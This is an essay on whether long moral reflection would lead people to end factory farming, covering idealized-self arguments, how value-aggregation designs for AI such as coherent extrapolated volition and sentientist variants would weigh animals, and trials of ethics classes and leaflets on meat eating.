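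She could instead choose the procedure she already favours, but people are often torn about how to reflect. If she values both consistency and her loyalty to humans, it is not obvious why she should choose a procedure that would have her give up the loyalty to keep the consistency. She could also leave the choice to her idealized self, but this is circular, because she needs a procedure to determine who that self is. Many bad procedures would also produce people who endorse them. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips, for example, might approve of the brainwashing.

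Carlsmith concludes that people have to create their values partly by choosing, and can treat their hypothetical idealized selves only as advisers. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that he could reject that self. By the same reasoning, a farmer could reject an idealized self who was vegan, and a vegan could reject one who was indifferent to hens.

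However, he thinks his possible selves might agree about a good deal, and he doubts that any remotely plausible one would want to spend its resources on torturing cats. This suggests that weak concern for animals would survive most kinds of idealization, but it gives much less reason to think that strong concern would.

### Refusing to reflect

People might also reject the whole exercise. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some people to limit reflection in the same way, and they think someone might protect an overwhelming concern for biological humans. A person who reflected on those terms could learn everything about pigs without reconsidering whether humans come first. Many animal advocates would probably set limits too, and would not agree in advance to accept a verdict in favour of battery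 cages. This isn't necessarily closed-minded, because someone who is already confident in a value has more to lose by letting a procedure she doesn't understand change it.

Others would reflect and then ignore the result. You may suspect that after countless years of thought you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance, but you would probably still buy them a birthday present. People could likewise keep eating turkey at family meals even if they expected their wiser selves to disapprove. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find such reflection senseless, assume it would not change them, or see their idealized selves as unpleasantly alien. They cite no survey to support this guess, but it is plausible.

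### Facts and free parameters about animals

The disagreement about animals combines questions of several kinds.

| Question | What it looks like | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How do farmed animals live? | A fact | Inspecting farms |
| Do fish feel pain? | Mostly a fact | Evidence from nerves and behaviour |
| How intense is a chicken's worst pain compared with a person's? | Perhaps a fact | Nothing available now |
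| How much happiness makes up for an hour of suffering? | A free parameter | Only people's deeper values, if there are no moral facts |
| Does equally intense pain matter less in a simpler mind? | A free parameter | The same |

If someone eats fish only because she believes they feel nothing, evidence like the kind Birch's team collected for crabs and octopuses could change her mind without changing her values. But such evidence never amounts to proof, so she also has to decide how likely pain must be before she gives a fish the benefit of the doubt, which is partly a value judgement.

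Singer and Kagan could agree about everything that happens in a chicken's brain and still disagree about how much its pain matters. A realist will say that at least one of them is mistaken, but an antirealist can say this only if one of them has deeper commitments that conflict with his view about the pain. Otherwise each is right by his own standards, and neither has a mistake to discover.

### Replies from people who expect convergence

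In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people expect convergence, including people with quite antirealist views. Some think that even a single world ruler would have a good chance of producing a near-best future.

One reason to expect different people's reflection to converge is that moral reflection usually feels directed. People who change their minds after careful thought can often give reasons that would have persuaded their earlier selves. They also tend to trust people who have thought longer about a moral question, which they rarely do about ice cream flavours. This suggests that humans share some method for making moral progress. It is weaker evidence that the method would settle every question, because most of the people whose reflection we admire come from cultures close to our own.

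Another reason to expect agreement is that some moral rules are useful to almost everyone. A society that cared only about building cathedrals and one that cared only about planting orchards would both need rules against theft. But these rules govern dealings between people who can help or harm one another. Hens are not parties to those dealings, so the moral rules that different societies are most likely to share protect hens least.

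The best reason to hope for convergence is that perhaps anyone who feels pain, or fully understands what it is like, can see that it is bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if something like this is true, or if the arguments for the correct view are simply much stronger than the others, then humans, aliens and AI systems might all converge. They think this is more likely than convergence among humans alone, because the preferences humans happen to share are too vague to lead them to one exact view. A hen's pain would presumably be bad for the same reason as a person's, so if people converge because they see that pain is bad, they would probably converge on concern for animals. But someone could fully understand the hen's pain and still ask why it gives them a reason to act.

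### How much agreement would end factory farming

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how humanity could reach a "mostly-great future," one with at least half the value of the best future it could feasibly achieve. They think this is a very narrow target, and that people could miss it by getting a single important question wrong. MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of what it could be. Ending factory farming requires much less agreement than reaching a mostly-great future, and his figure is not an estimate of the chance that it will happen.

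They also describe how two rival views might each rank improvements to the world, starting with curing the easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. The two lists could match for many items before diverging. Ending factory farming could be one of the shared items for many people who never agree about the moral weight of a chicken. These people would only need to accept that the animals' lives are mostly bad, that their suffering matters more than negligibly in itself, and that people gain fairly little from treating them this way.

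Someone who would skip a chicken meal to spare a stranger an hour of misery would also have reason to skip it for the chicken's sake, if the chicken's life is as miserable as that hour and they give the chicken at least about 0.01 of a human's moral weight. A person who chooses a weight of 0.02 and a person who chooses 1 would therefore both skip the meal, despite their fiftyfold disagreement. For such people to agree on what to do, reflection would only have to bring their weights above about 0.01, which is much easier than bringing them to a single value.

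Not everyone would end up in that range. Carruthers would not, because he denies that animal suffering counts for its own sake. Neither would someone who reflected carefully and settled on a weight of 0.001. People in the range might also fail to act on their views, though MacAskill notes that going without chicken costs very little in rich countries. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that wealth makes people altruistic, and estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of the income their fortunes could earn. But even 6% of a very large income would cover the cost of better food.

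The agreement would probably not extend to wild animals. Two people who voted to close the same farms might still disagree about a starving deer, because one wants to relieve its suffering and the other wants to leave nature alone. Better technology would make this disagreement more serious, especially if humans carried Earth's wildlife to other planets, as Ord imagines.

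## How the design of a reflection procedure decides what happens to animals

If people still disagree about animals after a long reflection, the procedure needs a rule for combining their preferences into a decision. Ten people in a hundred might intensely want to end animal farming, while most of the others mildly prefer to keep eating meat. Some reasonable rules would end animal farming in this case, and others would let it continue. The designer also has to decide whether to include animals among those whose preferences count.

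### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum (2020) examined proposals for AI systems that would follow the combined ethical views of society, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He argues that society has no single combined view for the AI to discover, because the result depends on three decisions that the designers have to make before the AI starts work: whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Yudkowsky accepts at least part of this when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

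Standing determines the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose values go into the procedure. If the base contains only humans, a hen's pain can affect the outcome only through humans who care about it.

A reflection procedure can classify the same person's values differently depending on the evidence it uses. A woman might buy the cheapest eggs, tell an interviewer that cages are cruel, and feel ashamed if she saw the hens. A procedure based on her purchases would count her as a supporter of cages, while one based on her interview would count her as an opponent. One that extrapolated her wishes would have to predict what she would do about the shame.

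Even designers who know exactly what everyone wants still have to choose a rule for combining those preferences. For example, averaging the moral weights that people give a chicken can lead to the conclusion that factory farming is wrong when a vote among the same people would not.

People can also make these decisions without noticing. Baum and Slavkovik (Kevin Baum, not Seth) observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that attempts to give AI systems human values tend to combine many people's views, often only implicitly. A company that trains a chatbot on the average of many people's ratings has chosen an aggregation rule and given animals no standing, even if nobody there discussed either choice.

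### How much agreement CEV requires

The 2004 version of CEV extrapolates from the billions of humans alive when the AI starts. Yudkowsky expected the procedure to revise itself in rounds, and says the majority could choose in a later round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are a fairly easy case, since far more people see a likeness to themselves in a chimpanzee than in a chicken.

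In CEV, the AI acts on human wishes that "cohere", meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, though "muddled" (self-contradictory) opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky says that if 60% of people had only a weak and muddled wish for something, 10% who firmly and clearly wanted the opposite might be enough to offset them. He also thinks countering coherence should be easier than creating it.

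A reflection procedure that gives more weight to strong, unmuddled values sounds promising for animals, but it could also give more weight to views that exclude them. Most people's liking for cheap chicken is probably weak compared with a committed activist's horror at how the chickens live. It may also be muddled, since many people who buy the chicken think needless cruelty is wrong. But activists can be muddled too, like a vegan who feeds her cat chicken, and extrapolation should clear up muddles on both sides. Someone who began with a vague fondness for meat might end up with a carefully worked-out version of Carruthers's view that animals have no moral standing, which would count for more than the original fondness.

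Yudkowsky adds that preventing something should take less agreement than steering humanity toward a specific future. He imagines an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand. He thinks this would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but might not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake. He trusts a distant self who says "don't do that" much more than one who says "do this". So if our wiser selves turned out to value hens for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI might protect hens without making anybody fond of them.

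Both sides of the dispute over farm animals can claim to be preventing something. Opponents want to stop the farms, and meat-eaters want to stop the AI from taking away their meat. According to Arbital, the AI should leave alone any matter on which people's wishes don't cohere. It should save people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would want that, but it should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. People who see eating chicken as a similar personal choice will conclude that the AI should leave the farms alone, while people who think the chicken has a stake in the matter will say that the AI is permitting a great harm. The rule about prevention can't settle this disagreement without a prior view about whether chickens count morally.

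Yudkowsky also weakened these rules two days after he wrote them. He worried that if the procedure always demanded compromise, nobody could get rid of a bad one, so he decided that a strong enough win should be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. The coherence rules became features of a pleasant society that humanity might later choose, rather than requirements of the starting procedure.

He refused to write in any inalienable rights, which would have been the most direct way to protect a minority or an animal, saying that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that whatever replaced the first procedure would contain a bill of rights, but whether it mentioned animals would depend on the humans whose values the procedure drew on.

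### A hundred people and five ways to decide

The outcome of reflection can depend heavily on how people's views are aggregated. In an invented example, a hundred people have finished reflecting and won't change sides. Ten oppose animal farming with a strength of 9, sixty favour it with a strength of 1, and thirty don't care. A vote would favour farming by 60 to 10, while adding up the strengths would oppose it by 90 to 60.

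| Rule | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60 in favour, 10 against | Farms stay open |
| Strength-weighted vote | 60 × 1 = 60 in favour, 10 × 9 = 90 against | Farms close |
| Minority veto | Any ten people who object strongly can block a practice | Farms close |
| Random dictator | One person, drawn by lot, decides | 10% chance that farms close, if people who don't care change nothing |
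| Moral trade | The ten compensate the sixty for giving up farming | Farms close, at a price |

The strength-weighted result depends heavily on how much the sixty care. If they cared slightly more, with a strength of 1.6, their side would total 96 and the farms would stay open. If good meat without animals reduced their strength to 0.1, they would total only 6. The procedure also has to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and there is no agreed way to do that. Asking people how strongly they feel gives everyone a reason to exaggerate, and measuring what they would pay gives the rich more influence.

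The veto protects the animals, but the same rule would let any ten people with strong feelings block contraception, religious schools, or the sale of alcohol. A society that gave every intense minority a veto would find it difficult to do much. Vetoes could be limited to practices that harm a third party, but the sixty may not accept that chickens count as third parties.

In a moral trade, people with different values each give up something they care about less to get something they care about more. Suppose each of the ten gives up something worth 7.5 to them, perhaps by paying for hospitals that the sixty want. If a concession is worth as much to the people who receive it as to those who make it, that makes 75 in total, or 1.25 for each of the sixty. Everyone gains, because the sixty each lose 1 and get 1.25, and the ten each give up 7.5 and get 9. Any total between 60 and 90 would leave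 both sides better off.

Whether the ten have to pay depends on what happens if the talks fail. If farming continues without a deal, the ten must pay the sixty at least 60 to end it. If farming stops unless everyone agrees to it, the sixty would have to pay the ten at least 90 to continue it, but it is worth only 60 to them, so there is no deal. The farms close in both cases, but in the second the ten pay nothing.

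### Whether a small minority could protect animals

Yudkowsky later wrote, on Arbital's page about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), that vegans and animal-rights activists should not need to seize control of the procedure to ensure that it protects animals. He argues that it doesn't seem that most of humanity would benefit hugely from hurting animals once superintelligence exists, so strong opposition from even a small part of the population should be decisive.

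He has in mind Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Bostrom devised for a person who is unsure which of several ethical theories is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, where they bargain. If one decision matters a great deal under a theory, its delegates can use most of their limited influence on that decision. If people take the place of theories, activists could use their influence on animals while meat-eaters used theirs on things that mattered more to them. This is close to the strength-weighted vote and the moral trade in the example, both of which led to the farms closing.

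The claim is plausible for ordinary meat-eaters, who want flavour and low prices and don't want chickens to suffer. It is less plausible for people who value the practice itself, such as hunters, ranchers and those whose religion includes animal sacrifice, because more technology won't make them want it less.

Yudkowsky himself worried in his 2004 text that perhaps only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice when the AI extrapolated them. The other 80% might then pass a rule letting anyone with computing power use it however they liked, even to create and torture innocent sentient beings. The rule would not disadvantage any of the voters, apart from the 20% who cared about fairness. He called this "a real possibility".

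Factory farming already has this structure. Chickens don't vote, and no voter is in danger of becoming a chicken.

Weighting votes by strength of feeling might still save the victims. If each of the 80 cared with a strength of 1 and each of the 20 with a strength of 9, the rule would lose by 180 to 80. But Yudkowsky also imagined that the unkind majority might rewrite the procedure to include only themselves, or make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. He had decided that a strong win should override compromise, and an 80% bloc that agreed among itself could be such a win. So a minority that cares strongly can protect animals only while the majority can't change the rules that give weight to strength of feeling.

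The Arbital page contains a harder version, in which 90% of people enjoy ruling over artificial beings so much that they outbid the minority even in a parliament. Yudkowsky suggests a safeguard with several stages:

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth.
2. It works out the CEV of those who contributed to the project, who can only approve or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the AI starts again from everyone but discards any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would act without caring about others.
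4. The contributors vote again, and if they reject this too, the AI shuts down safely.

Whether this would help hens depends on whether they count as "others" in the third stage. People already have almost unchecked power over hens, and most of them use it to get cheap eggs. If hens count, the filter would discard much of this desire for cheap eggs. If only humans count, the filter does nothing for hens directly, and the outcome for them depends on whether the contributors care about them.

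### Cederborg's objection

A parliament also needs a rule for when its members can't agree. In Bostrom's original proposal, delegates bargain knowing that if talks fail, one of them will get total power by lot (the "random dictator"). Thomas Cederborg objected to this baseline with a thought experiment in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Yudkowsky's summary of the problem on the Arbital page supposes that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as heaven is good.

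Suppose an ordinary person values heaven at 1, hell at −100, and an empty future at 0. If the talks fail, the random-dictator baseline gives her a 99% chance that someone decent wins the draw and a 1% chance that a sadist does. Her expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is slightly worse than an empty future, so she should accept an offer worth 0 to her. The sadists can therefore demand the entire future in exchange for not creating hell, and they don't have to bluff because they do want hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg and said that this was more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline.

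The objection is particularly damaging to the claim about animals. Suppose one person in a hundred would fill planets with animal fights if they won the draw, and that an ordinary good future is worth 1. Somebody who doesn't care about animals would still value the lottery at about 1. An animal advocate who thought the fights 100 times as bad as an ordinary good future is good would value it at −0.01, and would be ready to give up almost everything to avoid it. Her strong feelings would give her influence under a strength-weighted vote, but they make her easy to exploit under the random-dictator baseline.

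Cederborg's proposed fix is to give each individual meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. A sadist's wish to torment Alice would not count unless Alice had a say in the matter. This protects Alice because she is among the individuals whose values the procedure extrapolates. A procedure that includes only humans gives a hen no such influence, so a wish to torment the hen would count unless the opposing preferences of enough humans outweighed it.

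### Extrapolating every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes changing whose values the procedure extrapolates. Under his Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI would fulfil what all present and future sentient beings would agree on wanting if they thought for much longer in better conditions. He would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which could cover digital minds as well as chickens.

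Moret compares ordinary coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with a "men-CEV" that extrapolates only men's volitions. Men might come to care about women as much as about themselves if they thought for long enough, but they might not, so almost nobody would accept men-CEV if a version including everyone were available. Moret thinks that extrapolating only humans takes the same risk with animals, and that the risk is greater because people generally feel more for those who resemble them, and women resemble men far more than chickens do. He also asks us to imagine that men had confined, tormented and killed women on the scale on which humans now do this to animals. We would surely trust those men's reflection less.

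The Arbital page gives three replies to the proposal to include mammals. One is that we could be wrong to think mammals matter, and that if we are right, extrapolated humans will decide to include them anyway. Another is that extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, such as becoming God-Emperors who rule over other suffering animals. But the page points out that these two replies would equally justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. The builders could also be wrong to include the rest of humanity, and other people could also turn out to have horrible wishes.

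The third reply is that the project needs agreement from humans but not from other mammals, who can't fund it, stop it, or get angry with people who try to take over the world. If each group could add its own favourites, vegetarians would add animals and others might add their ancestors or the forests, and the coalition could collapse into a fight over who controls the AI. Giving one share to everyone now alive is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. People who care about animals can then use part of their shares to protect them.

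This is a good reason to expect a humans-only base, but a poor reason to think that such a base is fair to animals. Moret points out that CEV does not apply it consistently, since CEV includes infants, people in uncontacted tribes and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can't stop the project either. Arbital's reasons for including powerless living people are that ignoring them would be the act of a "jerk", that they will be present in the future, and that their relatives might take offence. The point about relatives is Carruthers's argument for protecting babies, and it excludes hens for the same reason. The other two apply to hens about as well as to infants. Moret adds that if including animals made no difference to the outcome, nobody would need to resist it.

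Bargaining power may not favour equality among humans either. A commenter on the Arbital page notes that a scheme designed to prevent conflict would give each person enough influence to keep them from defecting. Equal shares would reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. If a few powerful people negotiated the base, the treatment of animals would depend on those people's views about animals.

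Defenders of the humans-only base can also argue that it is easier to correct. Humans could vote to admit chickens later, but once chickens had a share, their extrapolated wishes would presumably oppose giving it up. Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning to justify starting with a collective procedure, which could later give each individual their own wish, whereas individual wishes could not be made collective again. The argument has some force, but although men did eventually extend the vote to women, women had campaigned for it, and hens can't campaign to join the base.

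### What a hen would want if she knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extrapolates people partly toward the people they wish they were, and it is not obvious that animals have wishes about what they are like. Moret answers that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so the AI does it for them using a model of each mind. He argues that if this is possible for people, it should be possible for simpler minds. He admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want, but thinks that every sentient being at least wants good experiences and wants to avoid bad ones.

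Yudkowsky found a similar problem with human infants. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might produce what he calls a super-infant instead of an adult human. He thought this would be terrible, but he could imagine a later civilisation disagreeing.

When a reflection procedure includes a hen, the result depends a good deal on how much it changes her. It could keep her desires and add only facts, as one might tell Fred, who wants a diamond, that it is in box B. A caged hen who knew about the open yard next door would presumably want to be there, and a hen who understood what happens at the slaughterhouse would not want to get into the truck. Adding these facts would give enough reason to oppose factory farming. It would also make the procedure look a lot like measuring the hen's welfare. Giving her language, abstract thought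 and a million years to reflect would be a much larger change, and the outcome would probably reflect the designers' choices more than anything about the hen.

A chicken's share of influence is a separate decision. About 10 billion meat chickens are alive on farms at any one time, or around 120 for every hundred people. Suppose 120 chickens join the earlier vote, each opposing its own confinement with a strength of 9, as the ten human opponents do. If a chicken's wish counts for 0.3 of a person's, the chickens add 324 to the opposition, more than five times the total of the sixty people who want meat. If it counts for 0.001, they add about 1, and the humans decide the matter much as before. Under Moret's proposal, the designers would therefore still have to settle the disagreement about moral weight in advance or leave it to the AI.

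A procedure that gives larger populations more weight also gives people a reason to change population sizes. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* warns that people could bias such a procedure by altering society itself, even through fertility policy or genocide. This would be easier with animals, since farmers already decide how many chickens exist. Moret worries that the AI could similarly create huge numbers of digital minds whose wishes are easy to satisfy. He would have the AI act at each moment on the wishes of those who exist then, and give new beings a share only once they exist. Existing beings, knowing how the system worked, would then have a reason not to create many new voters.

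Moret, the main advocate of giving animals a share, does not claim that anyone should try to implement his version. An AI designed to value many kinds of minds might create vast numbers of them and then misjudge their suffering. If an error reversed its goal, it would do the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. He also accepts part of the argument about the coalition, because he thinks that pushing for animals to have standing, against people who strongly preferred ordinary CEV, might cause a backlash that left animals worse off.

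### Farm animals and wild animals

People can protect a farmed pig just by stopping the harm they do to it, but a deer starving in winter needs someone to intervene. Several of these procedures make intervening much harder than stopping a harm.

Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that ten people want, with a strength of 9, to relieve the suffering of wild animals, sixty mildly prefer to leave nature alone (a strength of 1), and thirty don't care. A majority vote would still leave the deer to starve, and a strength-weighted vote would still favour helping them, by 90 to 60. The minority veto, which closed the farms, can't help the deer, because starvation is not a practice that anyone can block. If ten people strongly objected to interfering with nature, perhaps on religious grounds, their veto would prevent any help. Trade also becomes harder. If 9 is the most that each of the ten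 would give up for animals, and they each gave up 6 to close the farms, they have 30 left between them, half of what the sixty would want in return.

CEV's rules add to the difficulty, because the AI would need broad agreement on a specific plan. People who oppose farms roughly agree on ending them, but people who want to help deer may disagree about how. Deer with more food will have more fawns, so feeding them leads to questions about contraception, predators and how many deer there ought to be.

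The same preference for prevention could help wild animals that don't exist yet. Moret thinks an advanced civilisation might spread wildlife to other planets, because some people want life to fill the universe and others enjoy nature. Spacecraft could also accidentally carry microbes that might evolve into sentient animals. A minority that strongly opposed exporting animal suffering would be asking the AI to prevent something, which is what CEV's rules make easiest. That minority might therefore keep animals off other planets but fail to get help for wild animals on Earth.

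Moret's version would treat the two cases more alike, since the deer would have a share of their own and the AI would be responsible for suffering it allowed as well as suffering it caused. He thinks predators' wishes would not be a great obstacle, because a victim's wish to escape intense suffering is about the strongest wish a being can have. An AI acting on this view could end up feeding foxes something other than rabbits, on every continent, indefinitely. Many humans would see that as the destruction of nature, which would give them one more reason to refuse to build the AI.

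## Trials of moral arguments and information about eating meat

In the earlier example, ten of the hundred voters firmly opposed animal farming after they had finished reflecting. Nobody knows how many real people would reach that view, but several research teams have tested what happens when people spend an hour on the ethics of meat, read a leaflet, or watch a film about farms. These experiments come closer to reflection than a survey does, because participants have to consider arguments and facts that may be new to them.

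### An ethics class and the receipts for lunch

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expected that an ethics class would make no detectable difference to what students ate. Peter Singer and Bradford Cokelet, who both teach the ethics of eating meat, expected that students who studied it would buy less meat. The three of them tested this together on 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, and Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) published the results in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*

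For one week of the course, about half of the students studied the ethics of meat in their discussion groups, and the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity. The meat groups read ten pages by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering that farms cause. This is close to the main argument V makes in Huemer's dialogues. The students then discussed the reading for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms, and about a third watched all of it. The charity groups read an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a poor person's life.

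About a week later, the students answered an anonymous questionnaire. In the meat groups, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups.

The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know anyone would look at them. To leave out most snacks and drinks, they focused on purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheeseburger. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both the meat and charity groups. Afterwards, 45% did in the meat groups and still 52% in the charity groups. If each student counts equally, rather than each purchase, the fall in the meat groups was larger, from 56% to 45%.

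Hardly any students became vegetarian. The researchers checked the receipts of those who bought the least meat and found only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had bought no meat before the class either. The overall drop came from many students buying a little less meat. It showed no sign of fading, but most of the classes took place in November and the records stopped at the end of December, so it is only known to have lasted several weeks.

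The trial's researchers could not assign everyone at random, and they had receipts only for students who paid with their university card. They also gave every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a new vegan menu. Only a third of the students used the voucher, and about 10% of those in each set of groups chose a meal without meat. With so few vouchers used, this comparison could have missed a real difference of up to six percentage points in either direction.

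### What in the class made the difference

Either the film or the teachers might have changed the students' minds. Every assistant who taught the meat sessions was a vegetarian, and some told their students so. In a second trial, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tried to separate these explanations. This time, all 730 students read Rachels, about half saw the film in class, and most of the assistants ate meat. The researchers compared the receipts of 113 of these students with those of 226 students who were not taking the courses.

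The table gives the main results of both trials. The figures for the first trial are from after the class.

| Measure | First trial, charity groups | First trial, meat groups | Second trial, before class | Second trial, after class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 29% | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Agreed that they should feel guilty if they ate it | 25% | 37% | 32% | 42% |
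| Agreed that they planned to avoid it (the wording differed) | 37% | 42% | 27% | 34% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat | 52% | 45% | 51% | 42% |

In the second trial, students outside the courses hardly changed what they bought. The shift in opinion had no comparison group, because everyone who answered the questionnaire had studied meat, but the first trial suggests that the shift was real.

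The film did not change students' opinions. Afterwards, 51% of those who had seen it agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 56% of those who had not. Meat purchases may have fallen more among students who saw the film, but with fewer than 60 students in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The assistants' diets also made no detectable difference to purchases.

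This is some evidence that people respond to reasons, but it does not rule out social pressure. In the first trial, 59% of one assistant's students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 27% of another's. At the end of each session in the second trial, students could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Although everyone had read the same article, the share who pledged ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another, with 39% pledging overall. That is more variation than chance would produce. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

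The reading was also one-sided. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so any effect would probably go in one direction. The assistants raised objections in the discussions, but students did not have to read Carruthers. Students who had also read a good defence of human priority might have changed their minds less, or changed them back a month later.

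Still, a one-sided reading does not always persuade people. Singer's article seems not to have persuaded the charity groups, who were less likely than the meat groups to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. Perhaps they resented the article, or perhaps it made them notice how much they would have to give up. Rachels asks much less of a student who can order the bean burrito instead of meat. If people more readily accept conclusions that demand less of them, arguments about animals could become more persuasive as the alternatives to meat improve.

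### Climate and health reasons

The trial with the longest follow-up did not mainly concern animals. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante worked with 215 students in ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Half of the classes heard a talk of about 50 minutes on how meat production affects the climate and on the health benefits of eating less meat. The other half heard one on economic inequality. In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023), the researchers report on more than 100,000 meal choices. Students who had heard the talk about meat reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years. They ate less poultry and fish as well as less beef.

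The first-year results are harder to interpret. Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise an earlier paper by the same team, in which the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54% after the talk, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. According to the experimenters' own summary, reproduced in The Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, the effect weakened after the first semester but remained statistically significant (larger than chance would easily explain) for the whole academic year. The three-year paper uses about twice as many meals and probably deserves more weight. But even before the talks, students in the comparison classes chose meat more often, about two-thirds of the time, and such differences are hard to remove with only ten classes.

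If the effect did last three years, an hour of information can change what students eat for most of their time at college. But someone who gives up beef for the sake of the climate may care no more about cows than before, and might eat it again if farmers could raise cattle without emissions.

A French trial with 1,845 students measured opinions about policy instead of purchases. Students who took a three-hour workshop on climate change were 7 percentage points more likely than others to support costly climate policies, including a tax on beef and a university canteen without meat. The workshop was not about animals. But a society with strong concern for animals would probably end factory farming by passing laws, so a person's support for a costly law may be better evidence of such concern than what she buys for lunch.

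### Leaflets, films and the pooled results

Far more people receive a leaflet or see a video about farm animals than take a class on the subject. For a long time, researchers knew very little about whether the leaflets and videos worked. In *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour*, Bianchi, Dorsel and colleagues (2018) reviewed attempts to reduce the demand for meat and found two studies of written information about animal welfare. Participants in both said they intended to eat less meat, but no one had measured what they ate afterward.

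A team led by Maya Mathur then carried out the first meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of appeals to animal welfare. In its published plan, *Reducing meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare*, the team hoped that such appeals could turn widespread concern about farm animals into a change in what people eat. *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reported some support for this and concluded that the appeals could be consistently effective.

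Four years later, Mathur was a co-author of a much less hopeful paper. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, pooled only the more rigorous trials. To qualify, researchers had to:

- assign people at random to a treatment or to a comparison group that received nothing;
- have at least 25 people on each side, or ten clusters such as school classes in total;
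- measure what people ate at least a day after the treatment began.

The remaining 41 studies tested 112 interventions with about 87,000 participants. Some interventions used leaflets, films or lectures. Others moved the vegetarian dish to a better place on the menu, or put up a sign saying 95% of tasters liked the veggie burger.

The results are effect sizes, which here means the difference between the two groups' average consumption divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. If people in a town ate ten meals with meat a week on average, with a standard deviation of four, the average effect of 0.07 that the three researchers found would mean 0.28 fewer such meals a week, or one fewer every 25 days. If you picked one person at random from each group, the treated person would have eaten less meat about 52 times out of 100, compared with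 50 by chance.

| Trials | Number of studies | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 112 interventions | 41 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Appeals to animal welfare | 16 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Appeals to the environment | 15 | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Appeals to health | 18 | 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.17 |
| Leaflets and other educational materials | 15 | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.07 |
| Videos | 10 | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
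| Separate set of trials on red and processed meat only | 17 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.38 |

On average, leaflets and videos had no detectable effect on what people ate, and neither did appeals to animal welfare. The original researchers found no statistically significant effect in 95 of the 112 comparisons. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and when Green and his co-authors corrected for this, the overall estimate fell from 0.07 to 0.01.

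The larger figure for red meat is not encouraging for animals, because people who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken. A cow provides well over a thousand meals and a chicken about ten, so replacing beef with chicken causes many more animals to live on farms, usually in worse conditions than cows.

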